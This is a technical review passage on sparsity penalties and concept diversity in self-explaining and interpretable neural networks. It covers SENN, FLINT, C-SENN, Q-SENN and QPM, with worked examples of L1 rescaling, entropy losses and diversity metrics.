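| L1 penalty, strength 0.4 | 0.5 and 0 | Shrinks the values it keeps |
| Price of 0.08 per non-zero value | 0.9 and 0 | No usable gradient |
| Top-k rule with k = 1 | 0.9 and 0 | Same limit for every input |
| Learned mask of 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0 | Needs an extra trained part to choose the mask |

A top-k rule keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the others to exactly zero, without shrinking the ones it keeps. However, it keeps the same number of values whether an image has one notable feature or six. Jacquier and colleagues add that designers choose k arbitrarily, and that using a different k after training makes reconstruction worse.

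Jacquier and colleagues also found that a top-k rule works better with a penalty than without. In an ordinary top-k autoencoder, the reconstruction loss does not affect values outside the top k, so a unit can respond moderately to many kinds of images. They put an L1 penalty on those values only. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 units on the outputs of three vision models and scored each unit by how similar its most strongly activating images were to one another. For a standard image classifier on the Open Images dataset with k = 32, the average score rose from 0.189 to 0.290, and reconstruction quality hardly changed. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, it rose only from 0.416 to 0.445. The penalty is not applied to units that the rule selected for no image in the current batch, because nothing would counteract it and those units would stop activating altogether.

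A learned mask switches each concept on or off. In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023) use the image to compute the probability that each concept is on, then draw a 0 or a 1 with that probability. Multiplying the concept's value by this number either removes the concept or leaves it unchanged. Training encourages sparsity by pushing the probabilities towards a low prior that the designers choose. Panousis and colleagues contrast this with methods that limit the number of concepts for each class, because a mask can choose different concepts for two images of the same class. Their concepts are written descriptions that a vision-language model matches to the image, so the mask selects from concepts people already understand.

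### Four places for the penalty

Most papers say "sparse" without saying which numbers should be zero. A self-explaining network offers four choices, and they shorten different things.

A penalty on the concept values h(x) reduces the number of features the network detects in an image. In the running example, the values are 0.9, 0 and 0.4, and soft thresholding at 0.4 would change them to 0.5, 0 and 0. Since all ten digit classes share the same concept values, setting the third concept to zero removes it from all ten class scores.

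A penalty on the relevance scores θ(x) reduces the number of concepts treated as relevant to a particular class and image. The scores for "7" are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with an L1 norm of 3.5. The misleading score of −1.0 belongs to an absent concept, so the penalty can remove it, lowering the norm to 2.5, without changing the model's output for "7". A concept contributes nothing if either its value or its relevance score is zero, but a zero value means that the feature is absent, while a zero relevance score means that it doesn't matter for this class.

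Some networks give each concept one fixed weight per class. A weight of zero removes the concept from that class for every image. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, 2024) limits these weights to positive, negative or neutral and uses five features per class on average.

The last option is to reduce k, the total number of concepts. In the 2018 design, people choose k themselves. A penalty could reduce it by treating all the values of one concept across the training set as a group and penalizing the group's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values). This length has the same kind of kink as the L1 norm, but at the point where every value in the group is zero, so a whole concept disappears at once. Reducing k is different from shortening each explanation, because a network can use three concepts per image and still have hundreds that a reader must learn.

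"Sparse" in a model's name may refer to none of these. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, built a "sparse reconstruction autoencoder" that explains one output of a trained network through a few concepts. Its penalty applies to reconstruction errors, adding log(1 + q × error) for each feature of the trained network, where q is a chosen constant. This grows so slowly for large errors that the decoder can leave some features unreconstructed. Qi and colleagues wanted this because reconstructing every feature would fill the concepts with material irrelevant to the prediction. Some reconstruction is still needed, because without it the output itself could serve as the only concept, which would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't explain anything.

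### Sparse relevance scores in practice

The clearest results for sparse relevance scores come from models whose "concepts" are ordinary measured variables. In *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021) tried to find which variables in a set of time series influence which others. A variable x Granger-causes y if the function that generates y's next value depends on x's past. Their model predicts each variable from the past values of all of them, with a relevance score for each ordered pair of variables at each time lag. With 20 variables, the model produces 400 scores per lag at every time step.

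If Ψₜ is the table of scores at time t, the loss is

prediction error + λ(½‖Ψₜ‖₁ + ½‖Ψₜ‖₂²) + γ‖Ψₜ₊₁ − Ψₜ‖₂²,

averaged over time. The middle term mixes the L1 norm with the sum of squares, a combination known as the elastic net. The last term replaces the gradient penalty and discourages the scores from changing between one time step and the next. If they don't change at all, the model is an ordinary linear one with constant weights.

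The scores still do not reach exact zero, so Marcinkevičs and Vogt summarise each pair by its typical absolute score and apply a cut-off. To choose it, they train another model on the same series run backwards, where the influences should point the other way, and take the cut-off at which the two models agree best. They score agreement on a trivial answer, such as no influences at all, as zero. One of the rival methods they tested has the same problem. Its training procedure is designed to produce exact zeros, but it produced none on simulated brain scans.

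All the data were simulated, so the researchers knew which influences were real. They measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real influences found and the share of absent ones correctly ruled out. On a standard system of 20 coupled equations, the model scored 0.982, against 0.956 for the best rival. On a more strongly driven version of the system, it scored 0.885 and the best rival 0.886. On the brain scans, it scored 0.652, below another method's 0.728. Its largest lead was on populations of predators and prey, where it scored 0.961 against 0.834. There it also recovered the direction of the effects almost perfectly, using the sign of each relevance score to tell whether one population drives another up or down.

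Thompson and colleagues obtain exact zeros by building soft thresholding into the network. They divide the variables into explanatory features, which appear in a linear model, and contextual features, which a neural network uses to compute the linear model's weights. In their example of house prices in Beijing, location is the context. In the inner city, where few of the older buildings have a lift, having one makes no difference to the price, and a high floor lowers it.

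Thompson and colleagues limit the average L1 norm of the weights across the training data, so some cases can use more features than others. Suppose the network proposes weights of 0.9 and 0.3 for one house and 0.5 and 0.1 for another, and the limit on the average is 0.3. A final layer finds the threshold that meets the limit, here 0.4, and subtracts it from each weight, stopping at zero. The weights become 0.5 and 0 for the first house and 0.1 and 0 for the second, with an average norm of 0.3. After training, the threshold stays fixed. Contextual explanation networks had also used an L1 penalty, but they applied it to a set of fixed linear models that the network then blended. Thompson and colleagues point out that a blend of sparse models need not be sparse.

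They tested the method on energy readings from a house in Belgium, with 25 sensor and weather features and the time and date as context:

| Model | Test loss (relative) | Features used on average |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual lasso | 0.356 | 2.8 |
| Same design without the constraint | 0.387 | 25 |
| Deep neural network | 0.433 | 25 |
| Ordinary lasso (fixed weights) | 0.690 | 11.6 |

The constraint cut the list from 25 features to about three and also improved the predictions. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the model typically used no features. Thompson and colleagues explain that little happens in the house at night, so the indoor sensors are irrelevant. That is plausible, but when the model uses no features, its prediction is just the intercept and its explanation is empty.

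A version with a group penalty did even better on voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. It represents each of 16 vocal characteristics by five terms that enter or leave the model together, and uses age and sex as the context. Its relative loss was 0.113, against 0.263 for the next best method, and it used 1.6 characteristics on average. This result deserves some caution because Thompson and colleagues split 5,875 observations from only 42 patients into training and test sets, and age and sex may be nearly enough to identify a patient.

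### What did the 2018 paper penalise?

It is hard to tell which sparsity penalty Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, because their paper specifies neither a norm nor which numbers should be sparse. They write that they enforce diversity "through sparsity", but their printed loss has no separate sparsity term, and they never define L_h, the term weighted by ξ, in a way that involves the size of the concept values. Their conference poster also lists sparsity as the means to diversity, but it labels L_h as the reconstruction loss, which makes ξ the weight on reconstruction. The paper's appendix instead calls ξ the "sparsity strength parameter" and sets it to 0.00002.

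People who rebuilt the model had to guess. The blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* includes the sparsity term in L_h, so ξ multiplies both it and the reconstruction loss. The code published with the blog post has separate settings in its template for the concept loss (1) and sparsity (0.00002), which suggests that its authors took the small number to be the weight on sparsity alone. Sinha and colleagues describe the 2018 model as using simple sparsity penalties on the concepts. Their own model adds the L1 norm of the concept values with its own weight. Another re-implementation, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, describes the 2018 encoder as a plain autoencoder and mentions no sparsity term on the concepts. A version of the original code is public, but the blog post reports that it was not an official release and seems to contain a major bug.

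The choice matters because 0.00002 is tiny. If it multiplies the reconstruction error, training puts little pressure on the concepts to preserve information, unless the error is a large sum over all the pixels. If it multiplies the L1 norm of the concept values, the penalty in the running example is 1.3 × 0.00002 = 0.000026. A network that gives the correct digit a probability of 99% has a classification loss of about 0.01, nearly 400 times as much. In the soft-thresholding formula, a strength of 0.00002 would reduce 0.9 to 0.89998. If 0.00002 does multiply the L1 norm, the sparsity penalty probably had very little effect on the published concepts, so they are poor evidence for or against it.

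### The rescaling loophole

Making the penalty stronger would not be enough, because a network with learned concepts can reduce the L1 norm without switching anything off. The scale of the concept values is arbitrary, so the network can divide them all by 10 and multiply the relevance scores by 10:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concept values | 0.9, 0, 0.4 | 0.09, 0, 0.04 |
| Relevance scores for "7" | 2.0, −1.0, 0.5 | 20, −10, 5 |
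| Contributions | 1.8, 0, 0.2 | 1.8, 0, 0.2 |
| Class score | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| L1 norm of the concept values | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Active concepts | 2 | 2 |

The gradient penalty doesn't prevent this, because neither of the quantities it compares, ∇ₓf and θ(x)ᵀJ(x), changes. The prediction is the same function as before, so ∇ₓf is the same. The slopes in the Jacobian J are a tenth as large and the relevance scores are ten times as large, so their product is the same. The decoder can multiply the weights in its first layer by 10 and produce the same reconstruction from the smaller code. The sparsity penalty falls by 90%, and every other term in the loss stays the same.

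Switching off the third concept would reduce the norm only from 1.3 to 0.9, and it would lower the class score by 0.2 and remove some of the decoder's information. Rescaling reduces the norm more, without changing the class score or losing information. Dividing by 1,000 reduces it further still, so there is no natural stopping point.

This result is derived from the formulas, not from an experiment. It proves that the loss falls along this route, but not how far a particular training run would go. A run of limited length with a weight of 0.00002 might barely move. The derivation still shows that a low L1 norm is no evidence of sparse concepts unless something fixes their scale. It also applies to the basic loss of Sinha and colleagues, because their prediction networks and decoder can undo the same change.

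The two models with sparse relevance scores avoid the problem because their features are fixed measurements. For example, a network cannot multiply the room temperature by 10 so that it can use a smaller weight. When the concepts are learned instead, the network can evade a penalty on the relevance scores in the opposite way, by making the concept values larger and the scores smaller.

### Fixing the scale

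Penalising both the concept values and the relevance scores removes most of the incentive to rescale. For the first concept in the example, the two penalties, weighted equally, add up to 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9. Dividing the concept by c and multiplying its score by c changes the sum to 0.9/c + 2.0c, which can't go below 2√(0.9 × 2.0), or about 2.68. Penalising the contributions themselves would make rescaling pointless, but when all contributions are positive, their L1 norm equals the class score, so one contribution of 2.0 gets the same penalty as two of 1.0.

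A more common remedy is a norm constraint. In the sparse autoencoders of Jacquier and colleagues, the decoder multiplies each unit's value by a fixed list of numbers, called the unit's column, and adds up the results. Because every column is kept at length 1, a unit with a tenth of the value makes a tenth of the difference to the reconstruction, so rescaling increases the reconstruction error. This works because the decoder has a single layer. In a deeper decoder, later layers could amplify the signal again unless they were constrained too. The constraint also works only if the reconstruction term has enough weight to discourage rescaling, and a weight of 0.00002 might be too small.

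Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of a network's parameters, discourages rescaling but doesn't prevent it. Multiplying the last layer of the relevance network by 10 makes that layer's contribution to the penalty 100 times as large, so training settles on a compromise between small concepts and small weights. Qi and colleagues apply weight decay to the encoder, the decoder and the output weights, although this kind of rescaling wouldn't lower their sparsity penalty on reconstruction errors.

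A penalty can also ignore scale. Jacquier and colleagues divide the L1 norm by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For the values 0.9, 0 and 0.4, this gives 1.3/0.985 = 1.32. The square of this ratio, 1.74, roughly measures how many concepts are active. It would be 1 for a single active concept and 3 for three equally active ones. Dividing all the values by 10 changes neither the ratio nor its square.

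On its own, though, the ratio can still fall in a self-explaining network without any change in what the concepts contribute. Suppose the network divides only the third concept by 10 and multiplies only its relevance score by 10. The values are now 0.9, 0 and 0.04, and the squared ratio falls from 1.74 to 1.09, as if the third concept had almost disappeared, but that concept still contributes 0.2. Rescaling individual concepts this way is a special case of mixing them with a matrix and undoing the mixture in the relevance scores.

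Jacquier and colleagues close this gap by combining the ratio with columns of length 1, which fix the scale of each unit separately. On the image classifier and Open Images data with k = 32, the ratio penalty raised the similarity score from 0.189 to 0.265, slightly less than their other penalty did. It also improved reconstruction and made it less sensitive to the choice of k. However, it usually increased the number of dead units. For SigLIP2, another model trained on images and text, that number rose from 140 to 254 out of 8,192 at k = 64. The results support the remedy for the decoder's half of the loophole, but they don't test it for the relevance network's half, because these autoencoders have no relevance scores.

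## Whether sparse concepts are diverse

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted a few non-overlapping concepts to be enough to represent each input, and they relied on sparsity to achieve this. Spelled out, the argument has two premises:

1. A sparsity penalty makes the network describe each input with few active concepts.
2. If few concepts are active for each input, the concepts do not overlap.

The rescaling loophole casts doubt on premise 1, because a network can lower the L1 norm without switching off any concepts. Even if the scale were fixed and only a few concepts were active for each image, the argument would still depend on premise 2.

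Premise 2 has some initial plausibility because a penalty on the number of active concepts would discourage duplicates, but the L1 norm doesn't provide even this much pressure. If two concepts both respond to diagonal strokes, every image with such a stroke activates both, and one of them is superfluous. Dropping it would reduce the number of active concepts but need not lower the L1 norm. Suppose the decoder multiplies each concept by a fixed list of numbers and adds the results, and the two duplicates have the same list. One concept at 0.8 then produces the same reconstruction as two concepts at 0.4, and the L1 norm is 0.8 in both cases.

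The 2018 experiments don't show whether sparse concepts are diverse, because they didn't measure overlap between concepts. They measured accuracy, faithfulness and stability, and used visual inspection to assess whether the explanations were understandable. The published examples are not reassuring either. In the digit experiment, the prototype images for one concept were largely stylised 2s, so the concept may simply have meant "2".

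### Sparse concepts that explain badly

In a table with one row per image and one column per concept, sparsity requires most of the values in each row to be zero. Overlap depends on how the columns relate to each other, so a table can have very sparse rows and still have columns that are useless as concepts.

Two concepts can both stand for a diagonal stroke but be active on different images. On four images with such a stroke, one concept might have the values (1, 0, 1, 0) and the other (0, 1, 0, 1). Each image activates one concept, as it would without the duplicate, so removing the duplicate wouldn't reduce even a penalty on the number of active concepts. Something in the image must determine which concept is active, perhaps the exact position of the stroke. But if people can't see the difference, the two sets of prototype images will look the same to them.

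The opposite problem is a single concept with two meanings. The blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* gives the example of a digit concept that represents both thickness and roundness. Sparsity can encourage this, because a digit that is both thick and round activates two concepts if the network keeps the features separate, but only one if it merges them. The reconstruction term works against merging, since a decoder can't tell a thick, straight digit from a thin, round one if both produce the same concept value. Whether the features merge depends on the strength of the two terms and on how many concepts the network has.

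Parekh and colleagues saw such mixing when they gave their model only four concepts for the ten digits. Each concept responded to many classes, and pictures of what activated it mixed several patterns. On sketches of ten kinds of animals and food, the part of the model that explains predictions agreed with the part that makes them on only 19.5% of images with four concepts. Agreement rose to 57.6% with eight concepts and 90.8% with 24. The 2018 definition calls for a small number of concepts, but having too few largely forces the network to combine features.

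Class detectors are a harder case for the argument because they satisfy both its premises and its conclusion. If a digit classifier has ten concepts, each active for a different digit, then every image has exactly one active concept and no two concepts overlap. But the explanation for each prediction only restates the predicted digit.

This happens in ordinary image networks too. Norrenbrock took two standard sets of pretrained parameters for the same network and fitted sparse class weights to each. With the older set, the classifier used 4.7 features per class and reached 58% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the newer set, it used 1.1 features per class and reached 66%. Norrenbrock concludes that the newer features are already class detectors. The features in the sparser classifier therefore had no meaning beyond the class names.

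Finally, a concept might never be active. Such a concept adds nothing to a sparsity penalty and can't overlap with any other. A network with five concepts, three of which are always zero, therefore looks sparse and free of overlap, although it has only two concepts to use in its explanations.

### Rebuilding the 2018 model

The students matched the original accuracies and confirmed that a stronger gradient penalty lowers accuracy, but they found a much larger drop than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported in 2018. In the 2018 paper, accuracy on MNIST fell by only 0.4 percentage points, from 99.11% with no gradient penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one tried.

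The students could not reproduce the quality of the explanations. They had difficulty finding any image whose explanation made sense, and the ones they found were not typical. They warn against concluding that the original results were invalid, because many details affect such an experiment and they judged the explanations subjectively. This is still direct evidence against the design, because the students set out to make it work and published their code.

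They blame the concepts, arguing that a sparse autoencoder forces the network to represent an input with few concepts but doesn't guarantee that these are non-overlapping. They also object to prototype images, because showing the images that activate a concept most strongly is arbitrary, and showing those that activate it least could suggest a different meaning.

Their own version replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. Instead of one value per concept, the encoder outputs a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. The loss penalises the difference between each curve and a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1:

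β × ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

With β = 1, a concept with mean 2 and spread 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 2.3. A concept that ignores the image can keep mean 0 and spread 1 with no penalty. The concepts are independent in the standard distribution, so a larger β should push the learned concepts towards independence. The students therefore gave up sparsity and aimed directly for diversity. The means are rarely exactly zero, so nearly every concept contributes to every prediction.

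The β-VAE also gives users a better way to see what a concept means. The students vary one concept, hold the others fixed, and let the decoder draw the results. In their example for a 7, varying one concept turns a round blob into a 7 and then a diagonal stroke. This concept counts in favour of "7" and against "5". The drawings show much more than a few prototype images would, but a concept that covers such different shapes is still hard to name.

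The concepts also still overlapped. In the same example, the students point to two concepts whose drawings change in similar ways, and they conclude that the β-VAE reduces the problem but does not solve it. Theorists have proved that independence alone cannot identify the features that people would name.

A second group of students, who wrote *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, combined two β-VAEs. The first learns the "style" of a digit, such as its slant, and its decoder receives the correct label so that the style code doesn't need to contain it. The second learns the concepts, and its decoder receives the style code. This removes style from the concepts and leaves mostly what distinguishes one class from another, which is also what class detectors represent. Accuracy was comparable to the 2018 design's, and small changes to the concept values produced more recognisable digits.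 In plots of 4,000 test images, the concept values separated the classes clearly, but the students saw no clear gain in diversity over the original model.

### Lower entropy for each image, higher entropy for the batch

Parekh and colleagues designed a loss that takes the columns of the table into account. Their model, FLINT, is the one with fixed class weights and a separate, unrestricted network for the predictions. They want each image to activate few concepts and a random batch of images to activate many different ones. The second requirement is their definition of diversity, and they added it partly to prevent the concepts from becoming a reshuffled copy of the class scores.

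Both requirements use entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is distributed. For a list of concept values v, FLINT first computes shares that add up to 1, then their entropy:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₖ)),  E(v) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ).

Entropy is zero if one concept has the whole share and reaches its maximum, ln k, if all k concepts have equal shares. Parekh and colleagues use a loss that adds the entropy of each image's concept values, subtracts the entropy of the batch average, and includes an L1 penalty. They need the L1 penalty because entropy alone doesn't keep the values from growing, which often made training fail.

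With three concepts and a batch of three images, the entropies are as follows:

| Concept values for the three images | Entropy for each image | Entropy of the batch average |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0), (0, 0, 4) | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| (4, 0, 0) for all three | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| (4, 4, 4) for all three | 1.10 | 1.10 |

An L1 penalty alone gives the first two rows the same score, since every image in both has a norm of 4. The entropy loss is lower for the first row, where the batch uses all three concepts. The entropy loss is an improvement because it discourages a network from relying on one concept for everything.

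However, class detectors pass this test perfectly. If the three images belong to different classes, three class detectors would produce exactly the first row of the table. Duplicate concepts that alternate also pass. Their loss is even lower than that of one active concept and one inactive one, because they distribute the activity more evenly.

Having more concepts than classes doesn't help much. With 25 concepts and ten equally common classes, ten of the concepts could be class detectors, with a value of 8 for their own class and 0 otherwise, while the other fifteen are always 0. The entropy for each image is then only 0.07. The batch average contains ten values of 0.8 and fifteen zeros, and its entropy is 3.14, close to the maximum of 3.22. The exponential function gives an average of zero nearly half the share of an average of 0.8, so the fifteen unused concepts hardly lower the entropy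 of the batch average.

Parekh and colleagues got class detectors when they computed the concepts from the last block of layers in a deep network. Each image activated a single concept, and each concept responded to a single class. They avoided this by using earlier layers. They also kept the entropy terms weak in their deep networks, because such networks could easily make the concepts class-exclusive. The choice of layers and weights therefore produced much of the diversity that they had intended the diversity term to produce.

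They compared the entropy loss with an L1 penalty alone on the sketches, at several L1 strengths. They measured an explanation's length by counting the concepts whose contribution exceeded a chosen fraction of the largest contribution. With the entropy terms, explanations were about one concept shorter, and agreement between the two parts of the model changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But this comparison doesn't show whether the concepts overlapped less.

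Parekh and colleagues ran the 2018 design's public code with the default settings and found that its explanations used far more concepts than FLINT's on all four datasets. At low thresholds, most of its concepts counted as important, even though its L1 penalty was 2.56 times as strong as FLINT's. This would be expected if training reduced the penalty by rescaling rather than by using fewer concepts, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

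Some of FLINT's trained concepts detected features shared by several classes rather than a single class. One concept for clothing responded to the long sleeves of pullovers, coats and shirts, and one for photographs responded mainly to the wheels of cars and trucks. On MNIST, though, only 14 combinations of a digit and a concept had an average relevance above 0.2, so a typical digit had one or two important concepts. In a survey of 20 people about ten of the sketch concepts, 77.5% of the answers agreed with descriptions that the researchers considered correct, and 83.7% rejected deliberately wrong ones. This supports the claim that people can recognise individual concepts, but the researchers didn't ask whether two concepts meant the same thing.

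### Penalising correlation between concepts

A more direct approach is to penalise similarity between concepts. Qi and colleagues did this in 2017 by adding a "pull-away" term alongside their sparsity penalty on reconstruction errors. The term is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of concepts. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two concepts' values on each image, divided by the lengths of the two vectors of values. It is 1 for two concepts with identical values and 0 for two that are never active on the same image. Because of the division by length, rescaling a concept doesn't change the term.

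*C-SENN* applies a similar idea to a self-explaining network for driving scenes. It starts from the version of the model that Sawada and Nakamura had adapted to large images, and adds a loss called Barlow Twins. For every photograph, an object detector finds the cars, traffic lights and other objects, and the method replaces everything outside their immediate surroundings with noise. Let Rⱼₖ be the cosine similarity between concept j on the original photographs and concept k on the masked ones. The loss is

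Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ≠ₖ Rⱼₖ².

The left-hand sum is small if each concept responds the same way with and without the background, and so depends on the objects. The right-hand sum is small if different concepts have little in common. Another added term, the supervised contrastive loss, makes the concept values of images with the same label more similar.

The right-hand sum penalises duplicate concepts that are active together, which an L1 penalty can miss. It misses duplicates that alternate, such as the columns (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), because their cosine similarity is zero. It can also penalise concepts that are different. Wheels and headlights usually appear in the same photographs, so a concept for each would have a high similarity, and the network could lower the loss by making one concept less accurate.

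The driving dataset has four possible actions and 21 human concept labels, such as "green light". *C-SENN* learns 21 concepts of its own without using those labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of correct alarms with the share of cases found and reach 1 for a perfect model:

| Model | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network without concepts | 0.540 | 0.666 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.367 |
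| Sawada and Nakamura's version | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| Concept bottleneck with human labels | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 |
| C-SENN | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 0.618 |

The learned concepts did about as well as the labelled ones, better on two actions and worse on the other two. They were also only weakly correlated with each other. *C-SENN* attributes the low correlation to the contrastive loss, but it had introduced Barlow Twins as the term that keeps the concepts independent, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

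The concepts had little correlation with the 21 human labels either. One focused on the right-hand side of objects, and another on the place where objects meet the ground. The paper suggests that such concepts could lead to new insights, and the right-hand side of objects seems relevant to turning right. But 21 uncorrelated numbers are diverse without being understandable if they match nothing people would name. *C-SENN* also acknowledges that each concept covered several objects and that concepts tied to fewer objects would be easier to interpret.

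### Measuring whether features look at different places

The most detailed measurements of diversity come from a series of models for recognising birds, cars and other objects. These models first compute a map for each concept, or feature. The map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the feature responds at each location in the image, and the feature's value is the average of those numbers. If two features respond to the same place, they may be detecting the same thing.

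The measure, diversity@5, uses the five features with the largest weights for the predicted class. It converts each map into shares that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula as FLINT but across locations. At each location, it takes the largest of the five shares. It adds these up over the whole image and divides by five:

diversity@5 = (1/5) × Σ over locations of max(S¹, S², S³, S⁴, S⁵).

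If the five maps are identical, the largest share at each location equals any one map's share, so the sum is 1 and the score is 20%. If the maps don't overlap anywhere, each map's shares count in full, so the sum is 5 and the score is 100%.

The measure is based only on location, so two features for the colour and texture of the same wing would score low even though they mean different things, while two that detect the same feather pattern on the back and the tail would score high. Norrenbrock reports some evidence that the measure captures more than location. Among the models trained for diversity, higher scores went with lower correlation between the five features' values.

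Human concepts don't reach 100% either. A concept bottleneck model trained on labelled bird attributes scored 71.0%, perhaps because people describe several properties of the same body part. A higher score than this isn't necessarily an improvement.

### What sparse class weights change

Norrenbrock compared four models on photographs of 200 bird species. All of them use ResNet50, a standard image network with 2,048 features. The last column of the table gives the largest contribution to the predicted class as a share of the sum of all contributions to it, ignoring their signs. If a class has five features that contribute equally, this share is 20%. A high share suggests that one feature almost decides the class by itself.

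| Model | Accuracy | diversity@5 | Dependence on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all weights | 86.7% | 51.6% | 10.4% |
| Same network, at most five weights per class on average | 77.7% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| SLDD-Model | 85.7% | 67.2% | 46.9% |
| Q-SENN | 85.9% | 78.1% | 30.0% |

Comparing the first two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of sparsity. The sparse classifier in the second row uses the same trained features as the ordinary one in the first, but its class weights are refitted with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. Diversity fell by almost five points. Since the features didn't change, the five most heavily weighted features in the sparse classifier must overlap more than the top five in the ordinary one. Accuracy fell by nine points, and a single feature supplied about half of the total contributions in the sparse classifier.

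This result depends on the network. With ResNet50, sparse class weights lowered diversity on all four of the smaller datasets that Norrenbrock tested. With DenseNet121, they raised it on all four by between 4.5 and 9.5 points, and with Inception-v3 they raised it by less than two points each time. So sparse class weights have no consistent effect on diversity, despite the drop in the bird table.

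The SLDD-Model, which the same group published in 2022, makes three further changes. It adds a feature diversity loss, which penalises features with high activations and large weights for responding to the same region. It selects 50 of the 2,048 features. Then it holds the sparse weights fixed and continues to train the features, so they can adapt to the few classes that use them. These changes raised diversity by 20.5 points compared with sparse weights alone and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

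Sparsity may well contribute at this stage. If a class has only five features and training can change them, two features that carry the same information waste some of the model's limited capacity. Norrenbrock argues that this is why using five features per class prevents redundancy. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because the diversity loss, the smaller number of features and the additional training are all introduced together.

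Using 50 features for 200 species also helps keep features from becoming detectors for a single class. With five features per species there are 1,000 assignments, so the average feature is used for 20 species, and training pushes it towards something they have in common.

Q-SENN adds quantisation, which restricts each class weight to a single positive, negative or neutral value. With unrestricted weights, a feature can act almost as a detector for one species if its weight is large for that species and small for the others. With quantised weights, a stronger activation raises the scores of all the species with a positive weight for that feature by the same amount, so the feature can't separate them. Q-SENN also repeats the procedure four times, alternately recalculating the weights and retraining the features.

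Norrenbrock tested the two additions separately. Quantisation alone raised diversity from 67.2% to 70.9% and lowered dependence on the top feature from 46.9% to 29.2%. Repetition alone lowered diversity slightly, to 64.4%, and hardly changed the dependence. Together they raised diversity to 78.1%. The gain depends on the network, since with DenseNet121 the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN both scored 80.3% on the birds.

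The same pattern appeared on ImageNet with ResNet50. Diversity was 52.0% for the ordinary network, 50.0% with sparse weights alone, 58.8% for the SLDD-Model and 77.2% for Q-SENN. Accuracy, in the same order, was 76.1%, 58.0%, 72.7% and 74.3%.

All these experiments concern sparse class weights, whereas the 2018 paper claimed that sparsity in the concept values makes the concepts diverse. A direct test would train the same network with several strengths of that penalty and measure how much the concepts overlap each time. Neither the 2018 paper nor the two blog posts about rebuilding the model describe such a test. The bird experiments are indirect evidence, showing that a classifier can use few features per class while those features still respond to the same parts of the image.

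### Later models and a better measure

In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) found that diversity@5 is flawed because it depends on the scale of the activations. In a simplified version with two maps of four locations each, the maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) score 65%. If the network multiplies both by 10, the score rises to almost 100%, although each feature responds to the same place as before. The exponential function in the metric exaggerates large differences, so a network can appear more diverse just by producing larger numbers.

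Their replacement, SID@5, divides each map by its average absolute value before computing the shares. On bird photographs, the ordinary ResNet50 scored 57.7%, sparse weights alone 55.4%, the SLDD-Model 88.2% and Q-SENN 93.3%. This is the same order as before, which supports the earlier conclusion. But sparse weights alone now lower the score by only 2.3 points, and Q-SENN's lead over the SLDD-Model is 5.1 points instead of 10.9. The images and some training settings also differed, so scale may explain only part of the change.

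PIP-Net, a model that bases its predictions on learned image patches, had the highest score in the comparison, 99.1%. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe its features as highly localised class detectors, some of which have 99% of their activation on a single class. These figures illustrate the earlier objection about class detectors by showing that features can be almost perfectly separate in space and still explain very little.

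QPM (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model) gives every class exactly five of 50 features, all with the same weight. An optimisation procedure selects the features and assigns them to classes at the same time. It rewards features that correlate with their classes and features that respond to a small area, and it subtracts a penalty when two selected features correlate with the same classes. The researchers included this penalty because, without it, the procedure can select very similar features, which then develop into the same concept during further training.

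They tested the two additions separately on the birds. To measure redundancy, they found each feature's most similar partner and averaged the similarities.

| Version of QPM | Accuracy | SID@5 | Similarity to the closest other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 84.6% | 89.0% | 33.9% |
| Preference for small areas | 84.4% | 90.3% | 33.5% |
| Similarity penalty | 85.0% | 88.5% | 22.7% |
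| Both | 85.1% | 89.6% | 24.6% |

The similarity penalty removed about a third of the redundancy but slightly lowered the spatial score. The preference for small areas raised the spatial score but left the redundancy almost unchanged. Covering different areas and carrying different information are therefore separate properties, and each improved only when the researchers targeted it. All four versions use five features per class, so weight sparsity doesn't explain these differences.

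The successor models still rely on the feature diversity loss before they make the class weights sparse. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) requires many pairs of similar classes to share all but one of their features, so that the remaining one explains the difference. In the paper's example, the model tells two species of cowbird apart by a feature for the red eye. CHiQPM also adds a rectifier and a loss meant to make the features sparser and easier to recognise. It retains 99% of the accuracy of comparable non-interpretable networks. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts QPM to large pretrained vision models.

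Norrenbrock and colleagues expect features with several meanings to occur in QPM and in every interpretable model that learns its features together with the task, and they consider such features hard to measure. A feature that responds to both red eyes and dark wings could look distinct from the other 49 on every measure described here.

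## How representative concepts are selected

A concept can be representative because it is typical of many inputs or because it is important to the prediction. Grass appears in most photographs of cows and of horses, so a grass concept would be typical of both classes but would not help tell them apart. A red eye distinguishes one cowbird species from another, so it is important to that prediction, but few photographs in a bird dataset show it.

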